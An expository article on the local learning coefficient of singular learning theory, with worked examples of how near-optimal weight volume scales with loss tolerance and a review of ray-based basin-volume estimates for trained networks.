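# What the local learning coefficient says about a trained network: basin volume, robustness and compressibility

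## What the local learning coefficient is

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes one trained solution of a neural network, meaning one particular setting of its weights. Other settings near it perform almost as well, and λ is the exponent at which the volume of the region they occupy shrinks as the permitted drop in performance gets smaller. A larger λ means that fewer nearby settings work about equally well, so the weights need more precise values. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics for models with partly redundant parameters, such as neural networks.

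### Weights, loss and excess loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training chooses their values. If there are d weights, a complete setting w is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Each point gives a network with the same architecture, though different points may give the same function.

Given an input x, the network assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. The loss scores these probabilities against the outputs that actually occurred. Over n training examples the training loss is

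L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

the average negative log-probability that the network gave to the right answers. The cross-entropy loss of language models has this form. So does mean squared error, up to constants, if one reads the network's output as the centre of a bell curve. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole distribution behind the data, instead of over n examples from it. Nobody can compute L exactly for a real task, but the theory is about L, because its shape does not depend on which examples happened to land in the training set.

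Write w* for the trained solution, the setting that training reached. The theory treats w* as a local minimum of the population loss: no setting close by does better. (In practice one uses whatever minimum of the training loss the optimizer found, and hopes that the difference is harmless.) The excess loss of any other setting is

K(w) = L(w) − L(w*),

which is zero at w* and never negative in its immediate neighbourhood.

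Excess loss also has a meaning in terms of information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true distribution q to a model p is the average of log(q/p) over data from q; it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a code based on p uses length −log p(x) for the symbol x, so the divergence is the average extra length per symbol from using p's code instead of q's on data from q. The population loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the weights. If w* reproduces the data distribution exactly, K(w) is the divergence from that distribution to the network at w. If it does not, as is the case for any real network, K(w) is the divergence at w minus the divergence at w*.

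The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If a coin is fair and a model puts heads at 60%, the divergence is about 0.020 nats, or 0.029 bits, per toss. Switching units multiplies K by a constant, which leaves λ unchanged.

### Regular and singular solutions

At a minimum w*, the loss has no slope, so its shape nearby depends first on its second derivatives. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of these derivatives at w*, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions. The loss rises with the square of the distance from w* in directions of positive curvature, and more slowly or not at all in directions of zero curvature.

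A solution is regular when every curvature is positive, so that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It is singular when some curvature is zero. Statisticians usually apply these words to a whole model. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to small changes in the weights, and it equals the Hessian wherever the model fits the data exactly. Linear regression is regular as long as no input column is a linear combination of the others, but neural networks are not regular.

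The smallest example of a singular solution has two weights. Let a network multiply its input by u + v, and let the data follow y = x plus noise. With mean squared error as the loss, and inputs whose average square is 1, the excess loss is

K(u, v) = (u + v − 1)².

Every point (u, v) on the line u + v = 1, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99), gives the same function and has zero excess loss. All four entries of the Hessian are 2. Its eigenvalues are 4, in the direction that raises u and v equally, and 0, in the direction along the line, where raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

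Real networks have many such valleys. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit (a common artificial neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. Some redundancy also depends on the solution, not just the architecture. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, writes that in deep learning generally, the rank of the Hessian near a trained solution is far smaller than the number of weights, so most directions are flat to second order.

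### The volume law

Take a small ball around w* in which no setting has a lower loss than w* itself. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest excess loss one is willing to accept. The near-optimal volume V(ε) is the volume of those settings in the ball whose excess loss is at most ε. Provided that the loss is real-analytic (smooth enough to equal its own Taylor series near every point), V(ε) follows a simple law as ε goes to zero:

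V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, and c is a positive constant. When m = 1 the logarithm disappears, and multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ.

The ball must be small enough that it contains no minimum more degenerate than w*, since the most degenerate point in the ball determines the exponent for the whole ball. w* must also be a minimum. At a saddle point, as Levine notes, the loss decreases in some directions, so the volume does not shrink to zero and the definition fails.

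For many solutions, one can find λ without computing a volume. Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians who brought the theory to deep learning, gives the rule in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near the minimum looks like a sum of D′ squares, then λ = D′/2. A regular solution uses all d squares, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A loss with ten variables but only eight squares has λ = 4. The two-weight example has a single square, (u + v − 1)², so λ = 1/2, although half the parameter count is 1. Replacing u + v with a single weight s gives the loss (s − 1)², which is regular and also has λ = 1/2, so the extra weight adds nothing to λ.

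This kind of rewriting is valid because λ does not depend on the coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables stretches volumes by factors between two positive constants. Such a change can alter c but not λ or m.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a less trivial example. Its network compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, using a 2 × 6 matrix and six biases, 18 weights in all. In one solution, the six features point to the corners of a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do, and λ = 8.5. Another solution represents only five features, as a pentagon. The weights for the sixth can vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions, and λ = 7. The pentagon has the higher loss, 0.069 against 0.048. The two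 solutions share the same architecture and data, so a parameter count can't distinguish them, but the more accurate one has the higher coefficient.

In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) proves a similar result for certain points of polynomial networks, where λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group.

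Counting curved and level directions does not always give λ. A direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance is neither curved nor level, and it contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. Valleys can also cross. The loss K(a, b) = a²b² is zero along both axes, and where they meet, λ is 1/2 and m is 2, so the volume law includes a logarithm. Cases like these make the exact value of λ hard to find. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that each model generally needs its own mathematical analysis, and gives upper bounds where exact formulas are missing. For a large trained network, any quoted value of λ is an estimate from sampling.

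Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, observes that near a minimum the excess loss is at most a constant times the squared distance from that minimum. The loss therefore lies on or below a quadratic bowl, so its near-optimal region is at least as large as the bowl's. Since the bowl has exponent d/2, λ is at most d/2. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, λ is strictly smaller.

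### Dependence on the data

In a regular model, λ is d/2 whatever the data look like. In a singular model, it depends on the data as well as the architecture. Watanabe's paper gives the example of a small network with two hidden units, four weights and output a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x). If the outputs in the data are pure noise around zero, the best function is the zero function. The network can produce it with output weights of zero, with input weights of zero, or with two units that cancel. These sets of solutions meet at the point where all four weights are zero, and λ there is 2/3. If the data instead come from a network of this kind with two different, active units, all four weights affect the output, the solution is regular, and λ = d/2 = 2.

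It is tempting to read λ as the complexity of what the network has learned, and people do use it as a complexity measure. But the complexity is relative to the architecture. Lau and colleagues make the point with a deliberately odd model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is something simple, such as the identity function, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data follow f₁, the solution is w = 1 and λ = 1/2. If they follow f₂, the solution is w = 0, where w⁸ barely changes as w moves, and λ = 1/16. The lookup table is by any ordinary standard the more complicated function, and it has the lower coefficient, because this particular model finds it easier to express. Lau and colleagues concede that the example is contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly. That remains a conjecture.

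### Where the idea came from

Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, not for the solutions found by gradient descent. Bayesians compare models by their free energy, the negative log of the probability a model gives the whole dataset after averaging over all its parameter settings. For regular models with d parameters, the free energy contains a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. Watanabe (1999) proved in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* that for singular models the leading penalty is λ log n, with a smaller correction that involves m. Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold, and Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolving singularities guarantees that it exists and is rational.

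Watanabe's λ is a global quantity that describes a whole model on a given data distribution. It equals the smallest local coefficient among all the best-fitting settings. That is the right number for a Bayesian who averages over every setting, but a trained network sits at one solution, which need not be the most degenerate one or even a global minimum. So in 2023 Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei restricted the definition to a ball around w* and proposed a way to estimate the result in large networks. Their paper, *The Local Learning Coefficient*, appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025 and cites Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001) for the definition of λ.

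### The practical questions

Researchers now use the number to answer four questions about a trained network.

- How big is the low-loss region around the solution? The volume law gives the rate at which the region shrinks, but leaves the constant c open.
- How does the loss react when something disturbs the weights? If many nearby settings are almost as good, one would expect a random disturbance to do little harm, at least if it is of the right kind and size.
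- How many bits does the solution need? Specifying a point to within a large region takes fewer bits than specifying it to within a small one. When m = 1, by Lau and colleagues' reckoning, each halving of an already small tolerance costs about λ more bits.
- How far can one compress the network, by storing its weights at lower precision, deleting some of them or replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones, before the loss rises by more than one is willing to accept? Urdshals and colleagues argue that degeneracy is the leading influence here, ahead of curvature, and tested the connection on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

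## How near-optimal volume shrinks as the tolerance falls

The volume law is easiest to check with two weights, because the near-optimal volume is then an area that one can work out by hand. Let w₁ and w₂ each range from −1 to 1, so that together they fill a square of area 4, and put the trained solution at the origin. Compare four excess losses:

- w₁² + w₂²
- w₁²
- w₁²w₂²
- w₁²w₂⁴

Lau and colleagues illustrate the volume law with w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴, and Levine works through w₁²w₂². Small linear networks can have either product as their excess loss. Suppose the outputs in the data are noise around zero, the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is mean squared error. Then a two-layer network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ has excess loss w₁²w₂². If a third layer reuses w₂, the excess loss becomes w₁²w₂⁴.

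### Four areas

Take a tolerance ε of at most 1.

For w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal region is a disc of radius √ε, so V = πε.

For the loss w₁², w₁ must lie between −√ε and √ε, while w₂ can take any value in its range. The region is a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long, so V = 4√ε.

For w₁²w₂², the condition is |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε, which gives a cross whose arms run along both axes and narrow towards the edge. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every w₂ up to 1 qualifies as long as w₁ is below √ε, and this piece has area √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ can go up to √ε/w₁, and integrating that from √ε to 1 adds ½√ε ln(1/ε). The four quarters together give V = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

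For w₁²w₂⁴, the condition is |w₁|w₂² ≤ √ε. In the same quarter, every w₁ qualifies when w₂ is below ε^(1/4), which gives an area of ε^(1/4). For larger w₂, w₁ can go up to √ε/w₂², which adds an area of ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). The four quarters together give V = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term is much larger when ε is small.

Curvature alone can't produce these answers. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states that the volume at a regular minimum is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of all the curvatures. That works for w₁² + w₂². The other three losses have at least one zero curvature at the origin, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite area. The Hessians of w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin are identical (every entry is zero), although the exponent of ε in the volume is twice as large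 for the first.

### Bits per halving

We can express a region's area as the number of bits needed to locate it in the square. A region that fills half the square takes one bit, one that fills a quarter takes two, and in general the number is −log₂ of the region's share of the square. Bits are only a convenient scale here, and the section on description length covers whether they can be turned into an actual code for a network.

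| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of the square at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits at 10⁻⁴ | Bits at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Cost of halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 13.64 | 14.64 | 1.00 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 1.0% | 6.64 | 7.14 | 0.50 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 4.16 | 4.57 | 0.41 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2.40 | 2.63 | 0.24 |

The last column is close to λ in every row. If V = cε^λ, halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so finding the region takes λ more bits. The constant c affects the number of bits needed at a given tolerance, but not the number added by halving the tolerance.

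With more weights, the same arithmetic gives large factors. In the toy superposition network described earlier, the pentagon solution has λ = 7 and the hexagon λ = 8.5, so each halving of the tolerance divides the pentagon's volume by 128 and the hexagon's by about 362. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive the coefficient for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. At a typical solution, with few enough units that none is redundant, a unit with n weights contributes (n − 1)/2 to λ. One is subtracted because these units have a rescaling redundancy like that of ReLU units. A unit with ten inputs and five outputs therefore adds (15 − 1)/2 = 7 to λ, so each halving divides the volume by a further factor of 128. They treat 2λ as a local effective dimension, to which this unit contributes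 14.

Two of the costs in the table fall short of λ. The gap for w₁²w₂⁴ is small and comes from the 4ε^(1/2) term, which soon stops mattering. The gap for w₁²w₂² comes from the logarithm, and it is much more stubborn. When the tolerance falls from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the factor √ε shrinks by 29%, but the bracket 1 + ½ ln(1/ε) grows from 5.61 to 5.95 and makes up part of the loss. Differentiating the formula gives the rate at tolerance ε as

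1/2 − 1/(2 + ln(1/ε)) bits per halving.

This is 0.45 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. To bring it up to 0.49 one would need a tolerance of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

More layers make the problem worse. For a chain of ten layers with one weight each, trained on the same noise around zero, the excess loss is the product of the ten squared weights. λ is still 1/2, but m is 10, so the volume law contains the ninth power of a logarithm. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, about 98% of the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰ is near-optimal, and halving the tolerance reduces the log volume by only about 0.015 bits. Using that number as an estimate of λ would give a value more than thirty times too small.

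### Why the volume follows a power law

For a single weight u with loss u^(2k), where k is a positive whole number, the loss is at most ε when |u| is at most ε^(1/(2k)). The near-optimal volume is therefore proportional to ε^(1/(2k)), so the exponent is 1/2 for u^2 and 1/4 for u^4.

A product of such powers is small wherever one of its factors is small enough, whatever the values of the others. The near-optimal region therefore contains a slab around u₁ = 0, another around u₂ = 0, and so on. Each slab thins at its own rate as the tolerance falls, and the one that thins most slowly eventually holds nearly all the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, the slabs have thicknesses of order ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so the total volume is of order ε^(1/4) when ε is small.

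If two factors tie, a logarithm appears. In the earlier example, w₁²w₂², we can divide the range of w₁ into bands from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on towards zero. Each band is half as wide as the one before, but the permitted range of w₂ is twice as large, so every band contributes the same area, a fixed multiple of √ε. There are ½ log₂(1/ε) bands before w₁ reaches √ε, and multiplying this number by the area of a band gives the √ε ln(1/ε) term. With w₁²w₂⁴, if we divide the range of w₂ in the same way, each band has twice the area of the one before, so the bands nearest zero contribute most of the area and there is no logarithm.

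Most losses are not products of powers. Even w₁² + w₂² isn't one. But a substitution can turn it into one. Put w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, with v between −1 and 1, which covers the part of the square where |w₂| ≤ |w₁|. Then

w₁² + w₂² = u²(1 + v²).

The factor 1 + v² always lies between 1 and 2, so it can change the constant c but not the exponent. That leaves u². A small rectangle with sides du and dv in the new coordinates covers an area of |u| du dv in the old ones, so the volume is the integral of |u| for |u| up to about √ε. This scales as ε, so the exponent is 1. It would be 1/2 if the substitution preserved areas. Swapping the roles of w₁ and w₂ covers the rest of the square and gives the same answer, which agrees with πε.

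This substitution maps the whole line u = 0 to the origin, which is why it can simplify the loss there and why we have to keep track of the area factor. A smooth, invertible change of variables would leave the exponent unchanged even if we ignored that factor.

Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities guarantees that a substitution of this general kind exists for any real-analytic loss. We can cover the neighbourhood of the loss's minima with finitely many patches and choose coordinates in each patch so that the excess loss is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and the volume factor is |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d) times a smooth positive function. Repeating the integral above for one coordinate gives the exponent (h + 1)/(2k). A coordinate with k = 0 does not affect the loss and drops out. As Lau and colleagues explain, λ is the smallest of these ratios over all coordinates and patches,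 and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it in a single patch. λ is rational because h and k are whole numbers, and m is at most d because each patch has d coordinates.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to λ add. For example, keeping w₁² + w₂⁴ below ε requires both terms to be below ε, which limits w₁ to a width of order ε^(1/2) and w₂ to order ε^(1/4). The volume scales as the product of these widths, ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. Each quadratic direction therefore adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and each fourth-power direction adds 1/4.

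The recipe is intractable for most real networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland point to deep linear networks, which stack matrices with no nonlinearity between them, as one large family with known values.

### The influence of nearby minima

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so the origin is one of many minima. Around (0, 0.5), w₂⁴ stays close to 0.06, so the loss is approximately 0.06 w₁² and λ = 1/2. Around (0.5, 0), the loss is approximately 0.25 w₂⁴ and λ = 1/4. Every ball around the origin contains part of both axes. As the tolerance falls, the low-loss strip along the w₁ axis shrinks more slowly than the strip along the w₂ axis, so the exponent λ at the origin is also 1/4.

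The same thing happens in general because a ball contains at least as much near-optimal volume as any smaller ball inside it. If the near-optimal volume in a small ball around one minimum shrinks as ε^(1/4), the near-optimal volume in a larger ball containing it can't shrink faster. The coefficient at a point is therefore never higher than the coefficients of equally good minima arbitrarily close to it.

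The learning coefficient λ can be lower where lines of minima cross than elsewhere on those lines. For example, the loss w₁²w₂²(w₁ − w₂)² is zero along three lines through the origin. Away from the origin, only one factor is small at each point on these lines, and λ = 1/2. At the origin, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u⁶v²(1 − v)², with area factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

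The definition needs a small enough ball because a larger one can change the coefficient. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a ball of radius 0.4 around (0, 0.5) gives λ = 1/2, while a ball of radius 0.6 reaches the line w₂ = 0 and gives λ = 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that anyone who measures a coefficient therefore has to choose a scale. In a large network, nobody can check whether the ball is small enough.

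The coefficient at any best-fitting point is an upper bound on the whole model's coefficient, but the bound can be loose if the point is typical. Kurumadani reports that an earlier bound for three-layer networks was in some cases far from the known values, which suggests that analytical calculations have to be done at the singular points.

### Finite tolerance

So far λ has been a limit. Nobody trains or compresses a network to a tolerance of zero, and what a user can observe is how the volume changes around the tolerance that they care about. The natural measure of this is the local slope,

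λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε,

which is also the number of bits per halving at tolerance ε. It tends to λ as ε goes to zero. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the slope at a chosen tolerance in place of the limit.

The two can differ a lot. Take the excess loss

K = w₁² + 10⁻⁶ w₂²

on the same square. Both curvatures are positive, so the solution is regular and λ = 1. For tolerances up to 10⁻⁶, the near-optimal region is an ellipse with half-widths √ε and 1,000√ε. Its area is 1,000πε and the slope is exactly 1. At larger tolerances the ellipse would stick out of the square. Even at the edge, w₂ adds only 10⁻⁶ to the loss, so it is effectively free, and the region is almost the strip that belongs to w₁² alone. The slope is 0.61 at a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.52 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.502 at 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁴ the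 areas for this loss and for w₁² differ by less than 0.2%. For somebody who tolerates an excess loss of 10⁻⁴, the two solutions are practically the same, although one is regular with λ = 1 and the other singular with λ = 1/2.

The crossover also depends on how far the weights can move. On a square ten times as wide, w₂ adds at most 10⁻⁴ to the loss, so the slope changes at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. The slope approaches the same limit on both squares as the tolerance goes to zero. Several different small curvatures produce several crossovers. On a cube, the loss w₁² + 10⁻³w₂² + 10⁻⁶w₃² has a slope of about 1/2 well above 10⁻³, about 1 well inside the range between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and 3/2 below 10⁻⁶. If a network's curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude, the slope would rise gradually as the tolerance falls, without clear steps.

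Bushnaq and colleagues give a one-weight example, c²w² + w⁴ with c much smaller than 1. The slope is 1/4 at large tolerances, where the fourth power dominates, and 1/2 at small ones. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the change comes at a tolerance of about c⁴. (The paper prints c^(1/4), which looks like a slip.)

In these examples, the limiting slope overstates how much the volume shrinks when an ordinary tolerance is halved, but it can also understate it. The loss w⁴/(w² + 10⁻⁶) is close to w² until w falls to about 0.001, then flattens into a fourth power. Here λ = 1/4, but at any tolerance well above 10⁻⁶ the slope is close to 1/2. So at the tolerance one uses, the region can shrink quickly even if the coefficient is low, or slowly even if it is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, accordingly says only that a large λ means little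 near-optimal volume "just around" the minimum.

Logarithms cause a milder, correctable version of the problem. Differentiating the volume law gives a slope of approximately λ − (m − 1)/ln(1/ε). Slopes measured at several tolerances and plotted against 1/ln(1/ε) therefore approach a straight line with vertical intercept λ. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does something similar for a language model within a small subspace. It makes the estimate at three inverse temperatures (the sampler's setting for how strongly to penalize excess loss), takes the intercept as the coefficient and gets the multiplicity from the slope of the line. The multiplicity was 1.0012, so there was no sign of a logarithm. The correction only works if the tolerances are below any crossover. For w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂², extrapolating from three tolerances above 10⁻⁵ would give a coefficient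 near 1/2.

The theory takes the limit of zero tolerance because it describes Bayesian learning with ever more data. With n examples, the probability concentrates on weights whose excess loss is of order 1/n, which reaches zero only with infinite data. For a network trained on finite data, Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to treat small differences as noise. They also replace the excess loss with the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and the original network, so that altered weights count as equivalent only if the network behaves in nearly the same way. Their effective parameter count is twice the slope for this loss. They conjecture that a redundancy-free description of the network, accurate down to the chosen noise level, would need that many parameters. They call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest that it depends on the question. For instance,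 if one trains several copies of a network from different random starts, the spread between them may be a sensible tolerance.

Published estimates for large networks already involve such a choice, even if it wasn't deliberate. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) break the distribution of text down into patterns called modes, which range from strong (such as a common word pair) to weak (such as a rare one). They prove that, under certain conditions, deleting the weak modes from the data hardly changes the usual estimate. The estimate therefore describes a coarser loss than the real one, and raising the inverse temperature brings in finer detail. The conditions are demanding, though. With the settings used on a language model of 6.9 billion weights, the theorem requires every curvature to be below about 30, and the closest measurement they could find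 was a maximum of 150, in an image network with 270,000 weights. The theorem may well not cover the experiments it is meant to explain, but its picture of temperature as a resolution setting agrees with the worked examples here.

An estimate of this kind is therefore closer to the slope at some tolerance than to the limit, and for practical purposes the slope is often more useful. The number of bits needed to go from one tolerance to a smaller one is the number of times the tolerance halves, multiplied by the average slope over that range. For w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂², going from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ involves 13.3 halvings and takes 10.3 bits. Using the limiting exponent throughout would give 13.3 bits, and using the slope at 10⁻⁴ would give 6.7.

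## Exponent and size: estimating the volume of a basin directly

The slope of the volume law determines how much the near-optimal volume changes between two tolerances. The size of a basin (the near-optimal region around one solution) at a single tolerance also depends on the constant c, which can affect the size more than the exponent does.

The excess losses 1000w₁² and w₁² + w₂² on the square [−1, 1]² show that a lower coefficient doesn't always mean a larger basin. The first doesn't depend on w₂, so λ = 1/2, but it rises steeply in w₁, so the area where it is at most ε is only 4√(ε/1000). The second has λ = 1 and area πε. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01 the areas are 0.013 and 0.031, so the solution with the higher coefficient has more than twice the area. At ε = 10⁻⁴ they are 0.0013 and 0.0003, and the order has reversed. The two areas are equal at ε ≈ 0.0016.

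Leaving logarithms aside, if basin A has a lower coefficient than basin B, then A is the larger one only when

ε^(λ_B − λ_A) < c_A / c_B.

In a large network, this condition may not hold at any tolerance used in practice. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. Suppose two regular solutions have 1,000 weights each, and every curvature is four times as high at the first as at the second. Both have λ = 500, but the second basin is 2^1000 (about 10^301) times as large. If the first solution's coefficient were 490 and its constant were unchanged, its basin would still be smaller at every tolerance above 2^(−100), or about 10⁻³⁰.

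Since c, unlike λ, depends on the coordinates, we need a fixed way of measuring volume to compare basins. One natural choice is the distribution used to initialize the weights. The size of a basin is then the probability that a freshly initialized network lies in it.

### Measuring a basin with rays

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate this probability in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They compare an altered network with the trained one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained network's outputs to the altered network's, averaged over a set of inputs. The region consists of all weight settings that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without the divergence exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. Computing the divergence requires no correct answers, and it is zero at the trained weights even if training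 has not reached a minimum. It is also a stricter criterion than excess loss, because it excludes an altered network that has the same loss but whose outputs differ by more than the cutoff.

The basic estimate takes four steps.

1. Choose a direction in weight space at random, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move from the trained weights in that direction until the divergence reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r. A binary search finds it.
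3. Raise r to the power d, the number of weights, since a narrow cone of length r has a volume proportional to r^d.
4. Average r^d over many directions and multiply by the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball.

With two weights, this is π times the average of r², which for a circle is the usual formula for the area.

Huang and colleagues introduced this method in 2020, with the loss as the cost function and ordinary volume as the measure. A basin's ordinary volume is often infinite. For example, in the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose use, some pixels are always blank in the validation set, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Measuring with the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights keeps the total finite. Step 3 then uses an integral of the Gaussian density along the ray instead of r^d.

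### Why most rays are too short

An ellipse with half-widths 1 and 1,000 has area 1,000π, so the average of r² over all directions is 1,000, where r is the distance from the centre to the edge. But a ray at 45 degrees to the axes has r² ≈ 2, and half of all rays are shorter than that. Half of the average comes from rays within about a thousandth of a radian of the long axis, roughly one ray in 1,600. A random sample of 100 rays will probably include none of these, so the estimated area will be far too small.

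More dimensions make this much worse. For an ellipsoid with half-widths R₁, …, R_d, a ray in the direction of the unit vector u has

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + … + u_d²/R_d².

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction has a small component along almost every axis, with each u² about 1/d on average. The sum of u²/R² is therefore close to the average of 1/R², so r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which is dominated by the short axes. The volume, however, is proportional to the product of the half-widths, so it depends on their geometric mean, which is larger than the harmonic mean unless all the half-widths are equal.

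For instance, suppose half of the half-widths are 1 and the other half are 10. The harmonic mean of their squares is 1.98, so a typical ray has length 1.41. The geometric mean of the half-widths is 3.16, which is 2.25 times as long. Volume scales as length to the power d, so with d = 1,000 weights, a typical ray gives a volume about 352 orders of magnitude too small.

The method is still unbiased because extremely long rays would bring the average up to the right value, but they are so rare that nobody will ever sample one. In practice, the estimate is a reliable lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose note that, by Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). When estimates vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, an overestimate of 100 orders would be too small to notice, and its probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

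Preconditioning raises the bound by sampling flat directions more often. A linear map stretches each random direction towards the axes along which the region is probably long, and a correction factor compensates for the uneven sampling. If the region were exactly an ellipsoid, a map proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian would turn it into a ball, and a single ray would give the exact volume.

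Because large overestimates are so unlikely, the preconditioner that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate, so preconditioners can be compared without knowing the true volume. On the digit classifier, with 4,810 weights and 3,000 rays, preconditioning with the full Hessian made little difference, which surprised Scherlis and Belrose. Using only the Hessian's diagonal worked much better, as did using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps for each weight. These averages are practical for networks of any size.

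### Results on trained networks

Besides the digit classifier, Scherlis and Belrose measured an image classifier with 3.4 million weights (ConvNeXt Atto, on CIFAR-10 images) and a small language model (Pythia 31M). For Pythia, they estimated the probability of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained network at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

That averages about 39 bits per weight over 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. Some of this may be real, since trained weights can lie far out in the tails of the initial distribution. But the true probability can be much higher than the estimate, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimate is.

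The estimated volume decreased during training. In Pythia it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. The preconditioned estimates were somewhat higher than the plain ones throughout, but followed the same trend.

The experiment on ConvNeXt compared a normal network with a "poisoned" one, whose training loss had an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images, so it fitted the ordinary training data but generalized badly. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference showed up on test images and also on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. For much of the training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order switched at about 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the poison images also diverged strongly.

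Fan and colleagues applied the older method to the training loss and found the same in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding mislabelled examples amounting to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the basin noticeably smaller, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs.

### The measured slope of d/2

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff. On a plot of log volume against log cutoff, Pythia's points follow a line of slope d/2, as do ConvNeXt's for cutoffs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². A regular solution has this slope, but estimates of the LLC for neural networks are lower than d/2.

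One suggested explanation for the slope of d/2 is that KL divergence is less singular than the training loss. This is partly plausible, because some changes to the weights alter the outputs but leave the average loss the same. But changes that don't alter the outputs affect neither quantity. The other suggested explanation is that the Gaussian measure smoothly cuts off the flat directions. That makes the volume finite, but it shouldn't produce a slope of d/2. If a direction is completely flat, the Gaussian cuts it off at the same place whatever the tolerance, so the direction contributes nothing to the slope.

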